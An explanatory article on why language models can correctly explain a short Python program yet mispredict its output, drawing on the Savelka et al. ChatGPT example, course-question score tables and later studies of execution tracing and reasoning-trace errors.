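# Why language models can explain code line by line yet answer a multiple-choice question about it incorrectly

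## The short program ChatGPT could explain and write but not answer a question about

A large language model can correctly describe what each line of a program does and still pick the wrong answer when someone asks what the program prints. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published a clear case in March 2023. ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, explained a five-line Python program without a mistake and wrote a correct program with the same behaviour, yet it failed a two-option question about what the program would print. Later models answer that question correctly, but researchers still measure related gaps on longer programs, on the values that variables hold partway through a run, and when a model has to answer without reasoning first.

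The mismatch is a practical problem for someone learning to program, because people tend to trust a tutor who has just explained a piece of code well. Here, that trust would have led a student to a wrong answer.

### The program and the three requests

Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models (GPT) Struggle to Answer Multiple-Choice Questions about Code*, put this program at the head of a study of 530 questions from Python courses:

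| Line | Code | What the line does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `try:` | opens a block in which Python watches for errors |
| 2 | `value = input("Enter a value: ")` | asks the user to type something and stores it under the name `value` |
| 3 | `print(int(value) / len(value))` | turns the input into a whole number, divides that by the count of characters typed, and prints the result |
| 4 | `except ZeroDivisionError:` | names the kind of error for which line 5 is there |
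| 5 | `print("Very bad input...")` | prints a complaint if that error has occurred |

Lines 2 and 3 are indented under `try`, and line 5 under `except`. The last two lines form an error handler, which is code that runs only if a certain kind of error, here a division by zero, occurs in the lines under `try`. Dividing a number by its own length has little practical use, but every part of the program is beginner's material.

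The researchers asked ChatGPT to explain the program line by line and to write Python code with the same behaviour from a plain English description. They also asked what the program would output if the user entered 0, with a choice between "A. 0.0" and "B. Very bad input...".

ChatGPT explained the program correctly, including the line with the division, which is the hardest part. It wrote that this line converts the input to an integer and then "divides it by the length of the input value". The code it wrote was also correct. But it answered the question incorrectly, choosing B when the program prints 0.0.

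### Running the program by hand

Finding the right answer requires a few rules of Python. According to the Python documentation's *Built-in Functions*, `input()` reads the line that the user types and returns it as a string (a sequence of characters), without the line break at the end. If the user types 0, `value` therefore holds the character "0", not the number zero. The function `int()` converts a string that spells a whole number into that number. The function `len()` returns the number of items in an object, which for a string is the number of characters.

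According to the *Expressions* chapter of the Python documentation, dividing one integer by another yields a float, a number with a decimal point, and dividing by zero raises a `ZeroDivisionError`. The first rule is why option A is 0.0 rather than 0. When a program raises an error, or exception, Python stops normal execution at that point and looks for a matching handler.

With these rules a reader can run the program on paper for any input:

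| The user types | `int(value)` | `len(value)` | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 2 | prints 11.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | prints 0.0 |
| 000 | 0 | 3 | prints 0.0 |
| -5 | -5 | 2 | prints -2.5 |
| nothing, only the Enter key | raises a `ValueError` | Python does not get this far | stops with an error message |

The string "0" contains one character, so for an input of 0 the program divides 0 by 1. This doesn't raise the error the handler is meant to catch, which occurs only when the denominator is zero.

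No other input can bring up the message either. The divisor, `len(value)`, is zero only for an empty string, which a user enters by pressing Enter without typing anything. But an empty string doesn't represent a number, so `int(value)` raises a `ValueError`. Python needs both numbers before it can divide, so it never attempts the division. According to the *Errors and Exceptions* chapter of the Python documentation, a handler runs only if the exception matches the type named in the `except` line. This line names only `ZeroDivisionError`, so it doesn't catch the `ValueError`, and the program stops.

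Option B would be correct if the line read `len(value) / int(value)`. An input of 0 would then lead to 1 divided by 0, the handler would run, and the message would appear. The two versions contain the same names and symbols, so the right answer depends on which expression is the divisor. ChatGPT's explanation identified the divisor correctly.

Savelka and colleagues consider why a person might choose B. The most understandable mistake is to forget that `input()` returns a string and treat `value` as a number. That would explain B if the program divided by `value`, but it divides by `len(value)`. Taking the length of a number raises a `TypeError`, which this handler does not catch, so even this mistake should not lead to B. A person could also confuse the length of "0" with its value, or see a zero and a division-by-zero handler and look no further. Savelka and colleagues suspect something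 like the last of these in ChatGPT's case, writing that the needless guard "likely confuses GPT models" (the family of OpenAI models that includes ChatGPT). The answer B alone is not enough to determine which of these mistakes produced it.

### How a language model comes to an answer

ChatGPT did not run the program. To see what it did instead takes a little background on how such systems produce text.

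*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, called the context, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, which the textbook writes as p(w | context). Software then picks one token, often by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, and adds it to the end of the context. The model then computes new probabilities for the longer text, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. Each new token can therefore depend on both the user's words and everything the model has already written in its reply.

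On Jurafsky and Martin's account, this procedure can answer questions because an answer is a likely continuation of a question. Their example is a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, followed by "A:" to mark the place for an answer. The training text contains many questions followed by their answers, so a good model gives the token "Charles" a high probability after "A:", and "Darwin" a high probability after "Charles". Developers then train the model further on hundreds of thousands of questions and answers, a stage called instruction tuning.

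A model may need only recall to answer a question of fact. The question about the input 0 instead asks for the result of a short calculation, which a model can reach in two ways.

ChatGPT can answer immediately, without writing out any working first. For the multiple-choice question, its answer then depends on the probabilities of two tokens, p(A | question) and p(B | question), at the start of the reply. Any computation that favours one letter must happen inside the network, before the reply contains any text that could inform the choice.

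A model can also write out its working before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) popularized the term "chain of thought" for this, meaning "a coherent series of intermediate reasoning steps" that ends in the answer. The paper illustrates it with a word problem about a girl who gives away some flowers, in which the written steps give the number she has left after each gift. When the prompt, the text that the user sends, included a few worked examples like this, a sufficiently large model would write out steps for a new problem too. One advantage the paper names is that a problem with more steps gets more computation, since every extra token means another round of prediction.

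For the program above, the model might write in its chain of thought that the string "0" has one character, so the divisor is 1, and 0 divided by 1 is 0.0. The probability of answering A is then p(A | question and working), and the working contains the one fact that rules out B. Errors also carry forward. If the model had written that the length of "0" is 0, that mistake would make B a more likely final answer.

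Savelka and colleagues present the explanation, the code and the multiple-choice answer as three conversations. If they opened a new conversation for the question, ChatGPT's correct explanation was not in the context when it chose B, and could not have helped. Even if it had been, its sentence about the division would have given the rule (divide by the length of the input) but not the length for the input 0.

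### The comparison with students and with other models

Savelka and colleagues found the case striking because of the contrast with people. They argue that a learner who could write the program from a description and explain its execution line by line would "quite likely" answer such a question with ease. Someone who knows that the program divides by the length of the input, and knows what a length is, only has to count one character and divide. By the same logic, a student who picked B would have a gap in understanding that should also show up in their explanation, but ChatGPT's explanation had no such gap.

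The researchers inferred this about students without giving the three tasks to any. When they returned to the example later in 2023, they worded the inference more strongly, without new evidence about students. *From GPT-3 to GPT-4* (Savelka, 2023) says that such a student would "certainly" be able to answer, although the sentence before it begins with "presumably".

The later paper did add evidence about models by comparing three generations of OpenAI's systems on the same program and the same three tasks. The oldest, GPT-3, failed all three. Its explanation consisted of true but general remarks, such as that a `try` statement offers a way to deal with errors, and included little about this program in particular. GPT-3 answered B to the question about 0.

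The code that GPT-3 wrote was broken in several places. The lines under `try` only convert the input to an integer, which can never cause a division by zero. The division that the handler is meant for comes later, outside the `try` block, and uses an undefined variable, `length`. Savelka points out that the program would crash there. In current versions of Python it would stop even sooner, at `raw_input`, which comes from an older version of the language.

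GPT-3.5, the model generation behind the original ChatGPT, explained and wrote the program correctly but answered the question about it incorrectly. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, did all three correctly.

| Model | Line-by-line explanation | Code from a description | Question about the input 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | failed | failed | failed |
| GPT-3.5 | correct | correct | failed |
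| GPT-4 | correct | correct | correct |

Savelka sees a clear progression across the three models. GPT-3's wrong answer is the least puzzling result, since it could not explain or write the code either. GPT-4 performed as one would expect of a competent student. Only ChatGPT's result calls for an explanation, and Savelka finds it the most intriguing, because the model could explain and write the program but answered the question about it incorrectly. This suggests that models could describe and write this program a generation before they could work out what it prints.

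However, the table offers less evidence than it appears to. For the GPT-3.5 row, the paper shows only the original ChatGPT screenshots, reprinted, and not a repeat of the first experiment, so the two papers together document the mismatch once. It is also unclear which model the row describes. The text identifies GPT-3.5 as text-davinci-003, a model that researchers reached through a programming interface, but the screenshots come from ChatGPT, a closely related but different system.

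With two options, a model that picked at random would be right half the time, so GPT-4's correct choice is weak evidence that it had worked out the length of the string. Its correct explanation and code don't strengthen that evidence, because GPT-3.5 produced both and still answered incorrectly. ChatGPT's wrong choice is somewhat more informative, because a system that reliably worked out the result should not have chosen B. But if the software samples tokens randomly, the same question can get a different answer on a second try, and neither paper reports how often ChatGPT would have chosen B over repeated attempts.

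Savelka rightly calls the comparison "anecdotal", since it rests on one program and a few conversations. Neither paper reports what ChatGPT answered with an input of 7, with the handler deleted, with the two options swapped, or with an instruction to work out the length of the string first. Any of these changes might have switched the answer from B to A, and each would have suggested a different cause.

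## How often models missed questions about short programs

Savelka and colleagues built a study around the example and measured how often models picked the right option. They did not test whether the models could also explain or write the programs in the questions.

### The questions and the prompt

The 530 questions come from three Python courses. *Python Essentials 1* and *2*, which start from no knowledge of programming and go on to topics such as exceptions and object-oriented code, supplied 149 and 148 questions. *Practical Programming with Python*, a course built around projects, supplied the other 233. The researchers counted a question as having code if at least one full line of it was code, or if the options were code. They also sorted the questions into six types:

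| Type | Sample question with code | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| True/false | Is `2 + 2 != 2 * 2` true? (`!=` means "is not equal to") | False, since both sides are 4 |
| Identify a true or false statement | A program copies an empty list and adds an item to the copy. Which statement about the lengths of the two lists is true? | The copy is longer |
| Finish a statement | Right-sided binding means that Python evaluates `1 ** 2 ** 3` ... | from right to left |
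| Output | A loop takes 1, 2 and 3 in turn and inserts each at the front of a new list. What does the program print? | `[3, 2, 1]` |
| Fill in a blank | Which expression completes a function that returns True for negative numbers only? | `num < 0` |
| Other | A loop with six rounds contains a loop with four rounds, which prints an X each time. How many X's appear? | 24 |

The types reflect a question's wording more than the reasoning it requires. For example, the question about counting the X's falls under "other", the largest type among questions with code, although it requires much the same reasoning as predicting an output.

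The prompt introduced the model as a bot that is good at Python quizzes, gave the question and its lettered options, and ended with "The correct answer:". The natural continuation is a letter, so the models answered without first writing out any reasoning. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to 0, so the software always chose the most probable token. Some questions in the two *Essentials* courses have several correct options, and a partly correct answer to one of these counted as wrong.

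### GPT-3.5's results

The GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-003 answered 347 of the 530 questions correctly, or 65.5%. The researchers also tested a crude rule that always picks the option whose wording overlaps most with the question. It scored 23.4%, about the same as guessing among four options, so matching words was not enough to do well.

The model correctly answered 77.9% of the questions without code, but only 59.5% of those with code. The type of question mattered more. It scored 87.1% on the two completion types (finishing a statement and filling in a blank) and 60.1% on the rest. Savelka and colleagues expected this because these models are trained to continue text. The model correctly answered 53 of 110 questions about a program's output and 10 of 23 true/false questions with code. Random guessing would get about 11 or 12 of those true/false questions right.

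The researchers suggest three possible explanations for the gap between questions with and without code. The models may handle code less well than ordinary language, they may struggle with a mixture of the two, or the questions with code may be harder. Student scores on the same questions would help distinguish these explanations, but the study doesn't include any.

Part of the gap comes from the mix of question types, because output questions always contain code. Without them, the score on code questions rises to 160 out of 248, or 64.5%. The gap is still 13 percentage points, and the model did worse with code in each of the four question types that occur both with and without it.

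Some of the missed questions were easy. One asked about `assert var == 0`, which stops the program unless `var` equals 0. The model chose the opposite answer, that the program will stop when `var` equals 0. This error differs from ChatGPT's because the model got a single statement wrong, whereas ChatGPT had described each line correctly before choosing a wrong answer.

A companion paper by Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), *Can Generative Pre-trained Transformers (GPT) Pass Assessments in Higher Education Programming Courses?*, used the same questions and temperature but reports 341 correct answers for text-davinci-003 instead of 347. For its predecessor, text-davinci-002, the two papers report 301 and 342 correct answers, and neither explains the difference. The count of questions with code also varies, from 323 in the descriptions of the data to 358 in the results by type. Small differences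 between models therefore mean little. The gap between questions with and without code is more consistent, at 18 points in one paper and 20 in the other (76.3% against 56.7%).

### What GPT-4 got right and still got wrong

*Thrilled by Your Progress!* (Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) first reported GPT-4's results, and Savelka's later comparison, which describes the models as of August 2023, reuses them. GPT-4 answered 446 questions correctly, or 84.1%, although the figures by type add up to 448. It also gave immediate answers. Its instructions included the phrase "not expected to explain the answers", and the sample reply was a single option.

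| Questions | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All without code | 92/172 (53.5%) | 134/172 (77.9%) | 157/172 (91.3%) |
| All with code | 107/358 (29.9%) | 213/358 (59.5%) | 291/358 (81.3%) |
| With code: output | 28/110 (25.5%) | 53/110 (48.2%) | 86/110 (78.2%) |
| With code: other | 42/159 (26.4%) | 106/159 (66.7%) | 139/159 (87.4%) |
| With code: finish a statement | 10/27 (37.0%) | 22/27 (81.5%) | 25/27 (92.6%) |
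| With code: fill in a blank | 5/13 (38.5%) | 11/13 (84.6%) | 12/13 (92.3%) |
| With code: identify a statement | 10/26 (38.5%) | 11/26 (42.3%) | 16/26 (61.5%) |
| With code: true/false | 12/23 (52.2%) | 10/23 (43.5%) | 13/23 (56.5%) |

On output questions, the models went from roughly the level of guessing to more than three quarters correct. On true/false questions with code, all three stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing, but 23 questions are too few to tell whether this ability improved. GPT-4's 13 correct answers are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 37% to 74% (95% confidence interval). For the 110 output questions, the range is much narrower, about 70% to 85%.

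GPT-4 correctly answered 125 of the 183 questions that GPT-3.5 missed, but it missed 26 that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly. Savelka sorted the 125 questions by theme, and the most common theme was exception handling, variables that change value partway through, or indexing (picking out an item by its position). The program with the needless error handler would fit this theme too.

In one of these questions, the user enters 2 and 4, which the program stores as `x` and `y`. The program then runs `x = x // y` and `y = y // x`, where `//` divides and rounds down. The first line makes `x` zero, so the second divides by zero and the program stops with an error. The wrong options were all numbers, so GPT-3.5 missed this error when it chose one of them. ChatGPT had made the opposite mistake, predicting a division by zero that cannot happen.

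The next most common theme was long code, meaning more than ten lines or several separate pieces. The remaining themes were the exact formatting of printed text, basic concepts (16 questions), arithmetic (11), and questions whose correct answer is several options or a false statement (10). Another 14 questions did not fit any theme.

Savelka sorted only the questions that GPT-3 missed and GPT-3.5 got right. Among these, the largest theme was questions that require following several lines of code through a run, such as a function that calls itself to add up 3, 2 and 1. So GPT-3.5 could already get some questions of this kind right without writing out any steps. The themes don't show how often it did, because a success rate for each theme would also need the questions that both models got right or both got wrong.

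In *Thrilled by Your Progress!*, Savelka and colleagues also examined the 67 code questions that GPT-4 missed, sometimes asking them again with a different prompt, and proposed a cause for each:

| Proposed cause | Questions |
|---|---|
| Confusion over several steps of reasoning | 19 |
| Inconsistent answers or reasons | 14 |
| Relying on what the code seemed meant to do | 13 |
| An ambiguous question, with a defensible reading behind GPT-4's answer | 13 |
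| An error that appeared only at temperature 0 | 8 |

The misses in the last two rows, nearly a third of the total, are weak evidence of a lack of ability. Counting them as correct would raise GPT-4's score on code questions from 81% to about 87%, but that would be too generous because the researchers did not check the correct answers in the same way, and some may have been lucky.

The models may also have seen some of the questions in training, so some correct answers could have come from memory. Savelka considers this unlikely because the questions do not appear in known public datasets, but OpenAI has not disclosed its training data.

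### Wrong answers are not all cases of the mismatch

These scores do not show how often a model can explain a program yet answer a question about it incorrectly, because the researchers did not also ask for an explanation of each program. GPT-3.5 missed 145 of the 358 questions with code, so the mismatch occurred on at most 40.5% of them under this prompt. The true share could be far lower, since the model may have explained some of those programs badly too. For GPT-4, the upper limit is 18.7%.

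GPT-4 handled the original example correctly, but at least one of its misses showed the same mismatch between explaining code and answering a question about it. The question defines a function called `mystery`, which edits and rearranges a list, and each of its four options pairs a call to the function with a claimed result. When asked about the function separately, GPT-4 could explain it and identify the correct result. When it had to judge the four options together, it accepted all of them, though only one was right.

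Comparing average scores for writing code and answering questions doesn't settle the matter either, because the outcome depends on the tasks. *Practical Programming with Python* also has 69 coding activities. There, Savelka and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 earned 53.6% of the available points at the first attempt, less than its score on the multiple-choice questions. Raihan, Goswami and colleagues, in *On the Performance of Large Language Models on Introductory Programming Assignments*, found the opposite order. They used 100 multiple-choice questions from five online courses and four sets of coding tasks:

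| Model | Multiple-choice questions | Coding tasks passed at the first attempt (average) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 88.5% |

Raihan and colleagues conclude that models write code more reliably than they answer multiple-choice questions. But many of their coding tasks require one short function, while the projects in the other study include debugging and strict formatting rules. In a fair comparison, a model would write a program and then answer a question about that program.

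### Newer models on other questions

No published study appears to have repeated the 530-question test with models from 2025 or 2026. *Revisiting the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Assessments* (2026) evaluates five newer systems, including ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on tests and exam tasks from a university course. It reports noticeable improvement over the previous year on most of these assessments, along with several recurring kinds of error.

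The closest counterpart to the 2023 studies, *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (Yeltekin, October 2026), gave 13 models 60 questions about what short Python programs do. Half were true/false and half had four options. An AI model, Claude Fable 5, wrote them from a catalogue of 30 misconceptions that students have about Python, and people then checked the questions.

One question is much like the example from 2023. The program checks that a list has at least one item before it reads the first one. The list is empty, so Python never reads the first item, and the program prints "safe". One of the wrong options is the error that would occur if Python tried to read it.

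Claude Opus 5 and all three GPT-5.6 models in the study answered all 60 questions correctly. Two small models from the older Qwen2.5 family got 50. The perfect scores are strong evidence that the best current models can answer questions about short programs even when one option is misleading. It is less clear whether they can do so without reasoning first, because Yeltekin does not report whether the models reasoned before choosing. The 2023 prompts were designed to prevent that.

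## Describing each line, tracing a run and knowing the result

A multiple-choice score records only the final choice. ChatGPT explained the code correctly but got the answer wrong, and none of the three requests separately tested the intermediate step of tracing the code's execution.

### Four abilities that a question about code can test

| Ability | A correct response for the division program | Values it must contain |
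|---|---|---|
| Describing a statement | Line 3 divides the number by the count of characters typed | None |
| Writing code from a description | A program containing `int(value) / len(value)` | None |
| Tracing a run for the input 0 | `value` is "0", the number is 0, the length is 1, the quotient is 0.0 | All of them |
| Stating the result for the input 0 | 0.0 | Only the last |

*The Path Not Taken* (Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues, 2026) defines a trace as a sequence of pairs, each holding the statement that runs at that step and the corresponding program state, meaning the values of all variables at that moment. In these terms, describing a statement means giving a rule that turns any state into the next one. Tracing means starting from one particular state and applying one rule after another, and someone who knows every rule can still misapply one.

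ChatGPT's sentence about the division line is a rule of this kind, as true for 22 or -5 as for 0. ChatGPT never contradicted itself outright, because the sentence conflicts with answer B only when combined with the length of "0", which a good explanation of the line can leave out.

Writing the program doesn't require knowing a value either. A programmer can write correct code that divides by `len(value)` without working out a length. Savelka and colleagues cite education research that treats comprehending and generating programs as distinct mental processes, and they are not surprised that a model would not imitate all such processes equally well. This is a little at odds with what they expect of students.

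Of the four, only stating the result can be done in quite different ways. A reader can trace the run, guess, or rule out B for every number at once, without tracing any of them, because the divisor is never zero. A correct answer doesn't show which of these the reader did.

### How one character changes the result

The question with the inputs 2 and 4 shows how little a correct description may reveal about a result. Its program runs `x = x // y`, then `y = y // x`, and prints `y`. A line-by-line explanation would say that each line divides one variable by the other, rounds down and stores the result in the variable that it divided. If `/` replaces `//`, the explanation loses only the words about rounding down. The results are very different:

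| The user enters | With `//` | With `/` |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | `x` becomes 0, and the next line stops with an error | `x` becomes 0.5, and the program prints 8.0 |
| 4 and 2 | `x` becomes 2, and the program prints 1 | `x` becomes 2.0, and the program prints 1.0 |
| 9 and 2 | `x` becomes 4, and the program prints 0 | `x` becomes 4.5, and the program prints about 0.44 |

For positive whole numbers, the `//` version fails whenever the first number is smaller than the second. This condition follows only from the two lines together. The `/` version has a simpler overall behaviour, which is to print y²/x. A reader who has spotted this formula can get 16/2 = 8 without keeping track of `x`.

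The options that Savelka lists are a runtime error, 2.0, 8.0 and 4.0. A reader who overlooks the rounding would choose 8.0. The right answer can also be found without tracing the code. In Python, dividing one whole number by another with `//` gives a whole number without a decimal point, so none of the three numbers can be the output, leaving only the runtime error. Savelka does not report which number GPT-3.5 chose, so its mistake could have been in the operator or in the changing value of `x`. GPT-4's correct choice is equally hard to interpret, because both tracing and elimination lead to it.

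### Local and global understanding

Savelka and colleagues describe ChatGPT's explanation as correct "on a local level (i.e., line by line)". Local understanding means getting single statements or steps right, while global understanding means getting right what the statements do together, such as the result of a run or the purpose of the program.

"Local" covers both knowing a rule and applying it to the values at hand. A model can describe every line correctly and still state the wrong result. If it also gets every step of a run right, including the step that produces the output, then it has the right result and can only make a mistake in reporting the answer.

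A model that is right about nearly every step can still get many long runs wrong. If it gets each step right with probability p and its errors are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.99 and n = 50, this is about 0.61, so the model would get about four in ten of these runs wrong, assuming that no error cancels another out. These failures would look like a lack of global understanding, although each was caused by an error on a single step.

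This is one reason scores for whole traces can be so low. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) introduces TraceEval, a test with 1,050 execution prediction tasks in 14 programming languages. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, matched the expected answer exactly on only 5.6% of the tasks. Exact matching gives no credit for a trace that is mostly right, so this score doesn't measure how well the model understands single steps.

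### Right outputs with wrong intermediate values

If models reached results only by tracing, a correct output would normally come with correct intermediate values. *CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking models about both. Several language models wrote solutions to 60 problems from HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, two widely used collections of programming problems. The researchers kept 255 solutions, about four per problem, that passed the problem's tests and differed enough in wording. Each problem has about eight test inputs on average.

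The researchers then recorded the values of all variables as the programs ran. Language models used these records to write 243 questions, called probes, about intermediate values, and human experts checked them. A typical probe asks what value a certain line assigns in the second round of a loop.

Eight models predicted outputs and answered probes under several kinds of prompt. The direct prompt asks only for the answer, while the chain-of-thought prompt includes worked examples and asks the model to run the code step by step. The strict output score counts a problem as correct only if the model predicts every output of every solution. A more lenient score is the average share of a problem's solutions that the model handles correctly. The probe score is the average share of a problem's probes that the model answers correctly.

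| Model | Strict output score, direct | Average output score, direct | Probe score, direct | Probe score, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.62 | 95.44 | 18.96 | 64.93 |
| o3 | 83.52 | 95.74 | 9.73 | 67.60 |
| Claude-4.5 | 65.93 | 89.75 | 62.40 | 64.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.04 | 88.04 | 67.95 | 64.76 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 41.76 | 86.83 | 27.73 | 64.74 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.97 | 84.43 | 62.93 | 63.26 |
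| Claude-3.7 | 12.09 | 67.17 | 61.90 | 63.00 |
| Qwen-3 | 5.49 | 53.02 | 9.38 | 18.90 |

GPT-5 got all the outputs right on 84.62% of the problems but answered only 18.96% of the probes correctly. Gao and colleagues call this "superficial execution" and take it as evidence that models rely on shortcuts. Claude-3.7 got all the outputs right on only 12.09% of the problems but answered 61.90% of the probes correctly. Most of that difference comes from the scoring. Claude-3.7's average output score, which is more comparable to the probe score, is 67.17, slightly higher than its probe score. Using the average output score widens GPT-5's gap between outputs and probes.

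Outputs might be easier to guess than intermediate values, but blind guessing can't explain GPT-5's score. Even if every output were True or False, a model that guessed at random on each of eight inputs would get all eight right on about one problem in 256.

An informed shortcut is more plausible. Since all 255 solutions passed their tests, a model that recognizes what a function is for can often work out the output without tracing the run. For example, it can say whether 7 is prime without following the loop, and its answer will hold for every correct solution. But it can't work out the value of a loop variable in the fourth round from the function's purpose alone, because that value can differ from one solution to the next.

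The probes are also harder than randomly chosen steps would be, because the models that wrote them were instructed to look for the "most error-prone" step in a run. The test inputs were instead selected to cover as much of the code as possible, so some of the gap may reflect the choice of questions.

Even so, GPT-5's direct probe score is suspiciously low. Claude-3.7 did much worse on outputs, so it is unlikely to be three times as good at following intermediate values. GPT-5 and o3 may have responded to the direct prompt in a way that the grading didn't handle, or answered it with less effort than they used to predict the outputs.

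With chain of thought, seven of the eight models score between 63% and 68%, although their scores on outputs differ widely. This may be because about a third of the probes are ambiguous or marked with the wrong answer. A sample question that Gao and colleagues gave to the models writing the probes shows how a probe could be ambiguous. It asks for the value of `total` after a loop stops in "the input row [10, -1, 5]". The expected answer is 16, because an earlier row had already contributed 6, but a reader who takes this row for the whole input would say 10. However, five experts checked the probes and agreed closely, so the number of faulty ones is uncertain.

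The number of problems is also unclear. GPT-5's 84.62% matches 77 out of 91, but no whole number of problems out of 60 gives that figure, even averaged over the three reported runs.

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) finds a smaller gap in a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In reasoning mode, the model predicted 77.0% of final outputs on longer runs but only 65.5% of program states inside a loop. That comparison isn't quite fair to the model either, because the state questions require it to find the right moment in the run and give several values at once.

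A more direct approach is to read the reasoning behind correct outputs. In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) had experts do this for nine models on LiveCodeBench. Each response received three labels, and the experts did not know which model had written it. They called the reasoning sound only if it correctly described how the program gets from the input to the output.

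For Llama 3.2, a small general-purpose model, 55.1% of the correct answers rested on flawed reasoning. The share was 10.3% for Qwen2.5-Coder, a model trained for programming, and 0.2% for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska point out that the benchmark may have been in the last two models' training data. Still, the result makes it unlikely that strong models often reach the right output through wrong steps when they write out their reasoning.

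### Where written traces first go wrong

When a model writes out a trace and gets the wrong output, a reader can look for the first step that departs from the real run. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska give an example from Qwen2.5-Coder. The program starts with a set `arr` that contains only the number 1, adds numbers in a loop while `len(arr) < n`, and then returns the sum. For `n = 1` the loop never runs, because `len(arr)` is already 1, so the result is 1.

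Qwen2.5-Coder correctly wrote that the condition checks whether the length of `arr` is less than `n`. In the same step, it wrongly concluded that the loop would run once because `n` is 1. It then added 2 to the set and answered 3. ChatGPT showed the same gap between its explanation and its answer, but Qwen2.5-Coder's working is visible.

Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, looked for such errors using 427 Python programs, 164 from an extended version of HumanEval and 263 of medium or high difficulty from LiveCodeBench. For each program they prepared twelve inputs: five ordinary, five edge cases such as empty strings or very large numbers, and two invalid inputs that should raise an error. Four reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet) each wrote a trace and predicted the outcome for all 5,124 program-input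 pairs. Their success rates ranged from about 85% to 98%, depending on the model, the source of the programs and the type of input.

For each failure, three of the researchers independently labelled the statement at which the trace first went wrong and the main reason that the trace failed. Three others reviewed the labels. Adding up the published counts for ordinary inputs and edge cases gives 1,400 errors of nine types:

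| Type of error | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 670 | adding 2 + 3 + 1 + 2 and getting 9 |
| Indexing | 127 | missing a change between two neighbouring items in a list |
| Misreporting the final output | 116 | working out "aaayyyaba" but writing "aaayyyaab" |
| Skipping statements | 113 | leaving out updates to a value inside a loop |
| Not verifying a fact or following the logic | 99 | treating 2639 as prime, though it is 7 × 13 × 29 |
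| Misreading the input | 97 | confusing the length of an input |
| Control flow | 89 | judging two different characters to be equal in a condition |
| Misjudging a built-in function | 55 | giving a wrong MD5 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint |
| Hallucination | 34 | inventing large numbers instead of computing them |

Almost half of the errors are in computation, which includes arithmetic, counting and type conversion. About 8% are in misreporting the final output, the only category in which the steps are right but the result is wrong. Even there, it is debatable whether every step was right, because in the example the model had the correct characters but joined them into a string in the wrong order.

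Of 1,424 failures on ordinary inputs and edge cases, 746 began at a basic statement, such as an assignment or a simple update. A wrong overall result therefore often starts with an operation that any of these models could describe. This doesn't show that basic statements are especially hard, because programs contain many of them and the study gives no error rate per executed statement.

Abdollahi and colleagues found that the programs that caused failures had lower cyclomatic complexity, a measure based on the number of independent paths through the code. It averaged 2.78 for those programs and 4.10 for the ones without failures. This suggests that the difficulty doesn't lie mainly in combining many branches and loops. A short program that computes with very large numbers can be harder for a model than a branching program that handles small ones.

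The researchers also tested whether correcting the faulty step would fix the answer. For 439 failures due to computation errors, they ran the calculation the model had got wrong, gave the model the correct part of its trace and the true value, and asked it to finish. The model still gave 181 wrong answers, but in the other cases, about 59%, it could complete the run once it had the right value.

A single wrong value wasn't always the whole problem. In the remaining 41%, some models failed to use the value they were given, some also handled loops or branches incorrectly, and some made new mistakes. It would help to know how many answers would have changed if the researchers had simply asked the model to try again, but they don't report this. Another approach is to train models on the steps themselves, as *StepCodeReasoner* (2026) does with traces of intermediate values.

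Stronger models also make errors at single steps. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025) describes a case where Gemini 3 Pro treated NaN, the special value for "not a number", as finite. It therefore judged a condition false, missed the branch that the program takes, and predicted the wrong output. In another case in the study, the prediction contained the integer 0 where the program had the string "0". The original question about ChatGPT depended on the same distinction between a character and a number.

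### Predicting a run and changing its course

A model that understands how a program's parts work together should be able to follow a given run and also know how to make the program behave differently. Hasanov and colleagues built DEXBENCH to test this, with 445 pairs of tasks on short Python programs. In the forward task, the model receives a program and an input and lists the lines that will run. In the backward task, it has to change that input so that the program enters a part of the code it skipped the first time.

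A model is more likely to succeed by luck on the backward task, which accepts any input that reaches the target. The model may find one by reading the relevant condition without following the rest of the run. The forward task has only one correct list, and a single extra or missing line makes the answer wrong.

Hasanov and colleagues tested 13 models and report how often each solved the forward task, the backward task and both. The counts below follow from their percentages for a single attempt:

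| Model | Both right | Only forward right | Only backward right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 356 | 29 | 52 | 8 |
| Grok-4 Reasoning | 327 | 32 | 79 | 7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 293 | 71 | 65 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 195 | 59 | 116 | 75 |
| QwQ-32B | 47 | 34 | 190 | 174 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 45 | 55 | 156 | 189 |

Every model in the table solved only the forward task on some pairs and only the backward task on others. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that neither task alone reliably tests whether a model understands how a program runs. The weaker models solved only the backward task far more often than only the forward task, as one would expect if the backward task is easier to get right without a full trace.

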